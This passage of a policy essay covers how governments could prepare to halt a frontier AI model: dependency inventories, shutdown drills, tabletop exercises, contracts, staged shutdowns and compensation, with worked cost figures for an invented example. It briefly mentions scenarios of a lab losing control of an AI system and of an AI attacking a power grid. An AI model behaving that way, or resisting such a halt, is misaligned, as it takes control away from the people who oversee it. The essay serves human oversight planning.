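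A minimum service costs less to maintain than a full manual version of everything, and in many cases it should prevent the worst losses. It still needs information, so Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and regularly testing that staff can restore them. The regulator would also need its own fallback, so that it could manage a shutdown without the AI system it had just stopped.

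### Inventories and drills

A useful inventory would list each task that relies on a frontier model, with the provider, version and cloud service. It would also estimate the daily loss if the task stopped and how long staff would need to restore it. Officials could then estimate the losses from a halt before ordering one. US civilian agencies already publish yearly lists of what their AI systems do, but officials cannot tell from those lists how long the work could continue without the systems.

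Inventories go out of date quickly because software suppliers can change models without their customers noticing. They can also be hard to compile, as Pentagon contractors found when they tried to locate Claude in products they had bought from others. A complete list would also help an attacker choose targets, so the government would have to protect it.

A drill can reveal dependencies that a list misses. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on cyberattacks, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that agencies need realistic exercises because plans and checklists alone do not expose their weaknesses. Perez describes a fatal accident that supports this. In February 2026, a man's clothing got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

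No government appears to have publicly rehearsed ordering a halt to a widely used AI model while its own agencies worked without it. The nearest US examples are the two exercises on AI security incidents in the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The first brought together more than 50 experts for four hours in June 2024. SecurityWeek reported that it covered incidents threatening an AI system's availability, so participants may have discussed losing one. But the scenario was a cyberattack rather than a government order, and CISA kept the details private, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

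Private groups have come closer. The Global Resilience Federation, a nonprofit, scheduled an online exercise, free for government staff, for June 24, 2026, when Fable 5 happened to be offline. According to the GovEvents listing, *AI Interrupted*, the exercise would test the minimum service that organizations could maintain when AI failed. That is the right question, but three hours of discussion cannot show whether staff can do the work without AI.

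Other exercises have tested decisions at the top of government. The research organization RAND has simulated meetings of the White House committee that would recommend a response to an AI crisis. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier laboratory may have lost control of a system. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are also planning for a public revolt.

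RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the exercise most relevant to dependence. Criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. When an equally capable open-weight model appeared, the government lost its leverage over the developer. The exercise supports the worry that governments may hesitate to stop a model they have funded, although its participants faced no real political consequences.

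A proper drill would switch models off. An agency could start with one office and one provider for a day, then repeat the test with all frontier models. It should give staff little notice and measure which work stopped. In the invented example, switching off all three functions for a day would cost $13 million, so it would make sense to test small parts in quiet periods. Short drills can show whether anyone still knows the old procedure, but they cannot reveal the backlogs and exhaustion of a long halt.

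### Contracts, staged shutdowns and compensation

Contracts could require a provider to comply when a government orders a halt, return the customer's data and, if the order allowed it, offer an older model. These terms are compatible with a no-disable clause, which forbids the provider to stop service on its own initiative. Providers would probably charge more for accepting these duties. A contract would also give a foreign customer little protection if the provider's own government had issued the order.

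A staged shutdown would stop less important uses first and give essential services time to prepare. Electricity companies do something similar in a shortage, cutting power to some areas but sparing major hospitals. The main objection is that a faulty model may do the most harm in an essential service.

The invented example shows when staging a halt makes sense. If the government has a fallback that works without AI but takes three days to set up for the two expensive functions, stopping everything at once for 14 days would cost $38 million. Letting those two functions keep using the model while staff set up the fallback would reduce the cost to $2 million, but the danger would continue for three of the 14 days.

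If a $1 billion accident is equally likely on each day and could come only from those two functions, staging is cheaper overall than stopping everything immediately as long as the chance of an accident over the 14 days is below about 17 percent. Above that, an immediate halt is better. A staged halt is worthwhile when the suspected chance of an accident is as low as about 0.25 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for an immediate halt. Staging would be a good response to a worrying test result but a bad one to an AI system already attacking a power grid.

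Compensation would shift the losses caused by a halt from users to taxpayers, without reducing them. That could make a halt easier to defend, especially if small businesses would otherwise bear much of the cost. But a promised scheme can still run short of money, as the US payments for removing Huawei equipment did.

The stronger objection to compensating users for a halt is that those who expect full compensation have less reason to prepare. A government could pay only those who had tested a fallback, or pay a fixed amount per day so that organizations that recovered quickly could keep any money beyond their losses. Compensating the provider is harder to justify when its model caused the danger, though it might be fair if the government turned out to be wrong about the danger.

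### The case against preparing

Fallbacks cost money every year and may never be needed. In the invented example, a fallback saves $132 million in a 14-day halt. If a government expects one such halt every 20 years, it should be willing to spend only about $6.6 million a year preparing for it. A fallback would also help in ordinary outages and make officials more willing to stop a dangerous model, so it is worth more than this. But for many minor uses of AI, the sceptics are probably right that a manual backup isn't worth the expense.

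Preparations also become less useful as staff leave and procedures change, and the emergency that comes may not be the one planners expected. Mengesha and colleagues describe how a fixed set of 15 US disaster scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of which involved terrorism, went on shaping federal planning long after the threats had changed. Britain treated pandemic influenza as its top risk for years, yet its plans did not anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms. These examples are a good argument for practicing the loss of a model whatever the cause, instead of preparing for one detailed scenario of how AI goes wrong.

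Governments could also abuse the power to stop AI. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a stronger shutdown law would give such officials another way to punish critics. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand governments' authority over AI and delay some of its benefits, but they argue that limited oversight now could avoid much more intrusive control later. That is plausible, but temporary emergency powers can become permanent, so the expiry dates and prompt review in Perez's proposal are very important.

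Needless halts also do harm. The June order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend computer networks. Preparation could make needless halts more common by making halts cheaper. Suppose a government with a fallback orders a 14-day halt whenever it sees a 4 percent chance of a $1 billion accident. Every 25 halts would cost $950 million and, on average, prevent one accident, so by this calculation the policy is barely worthwhile. But the other 24 halts would be unnecessary, and after a dozen halts with no visible danger, many users would look for ways around the next one.
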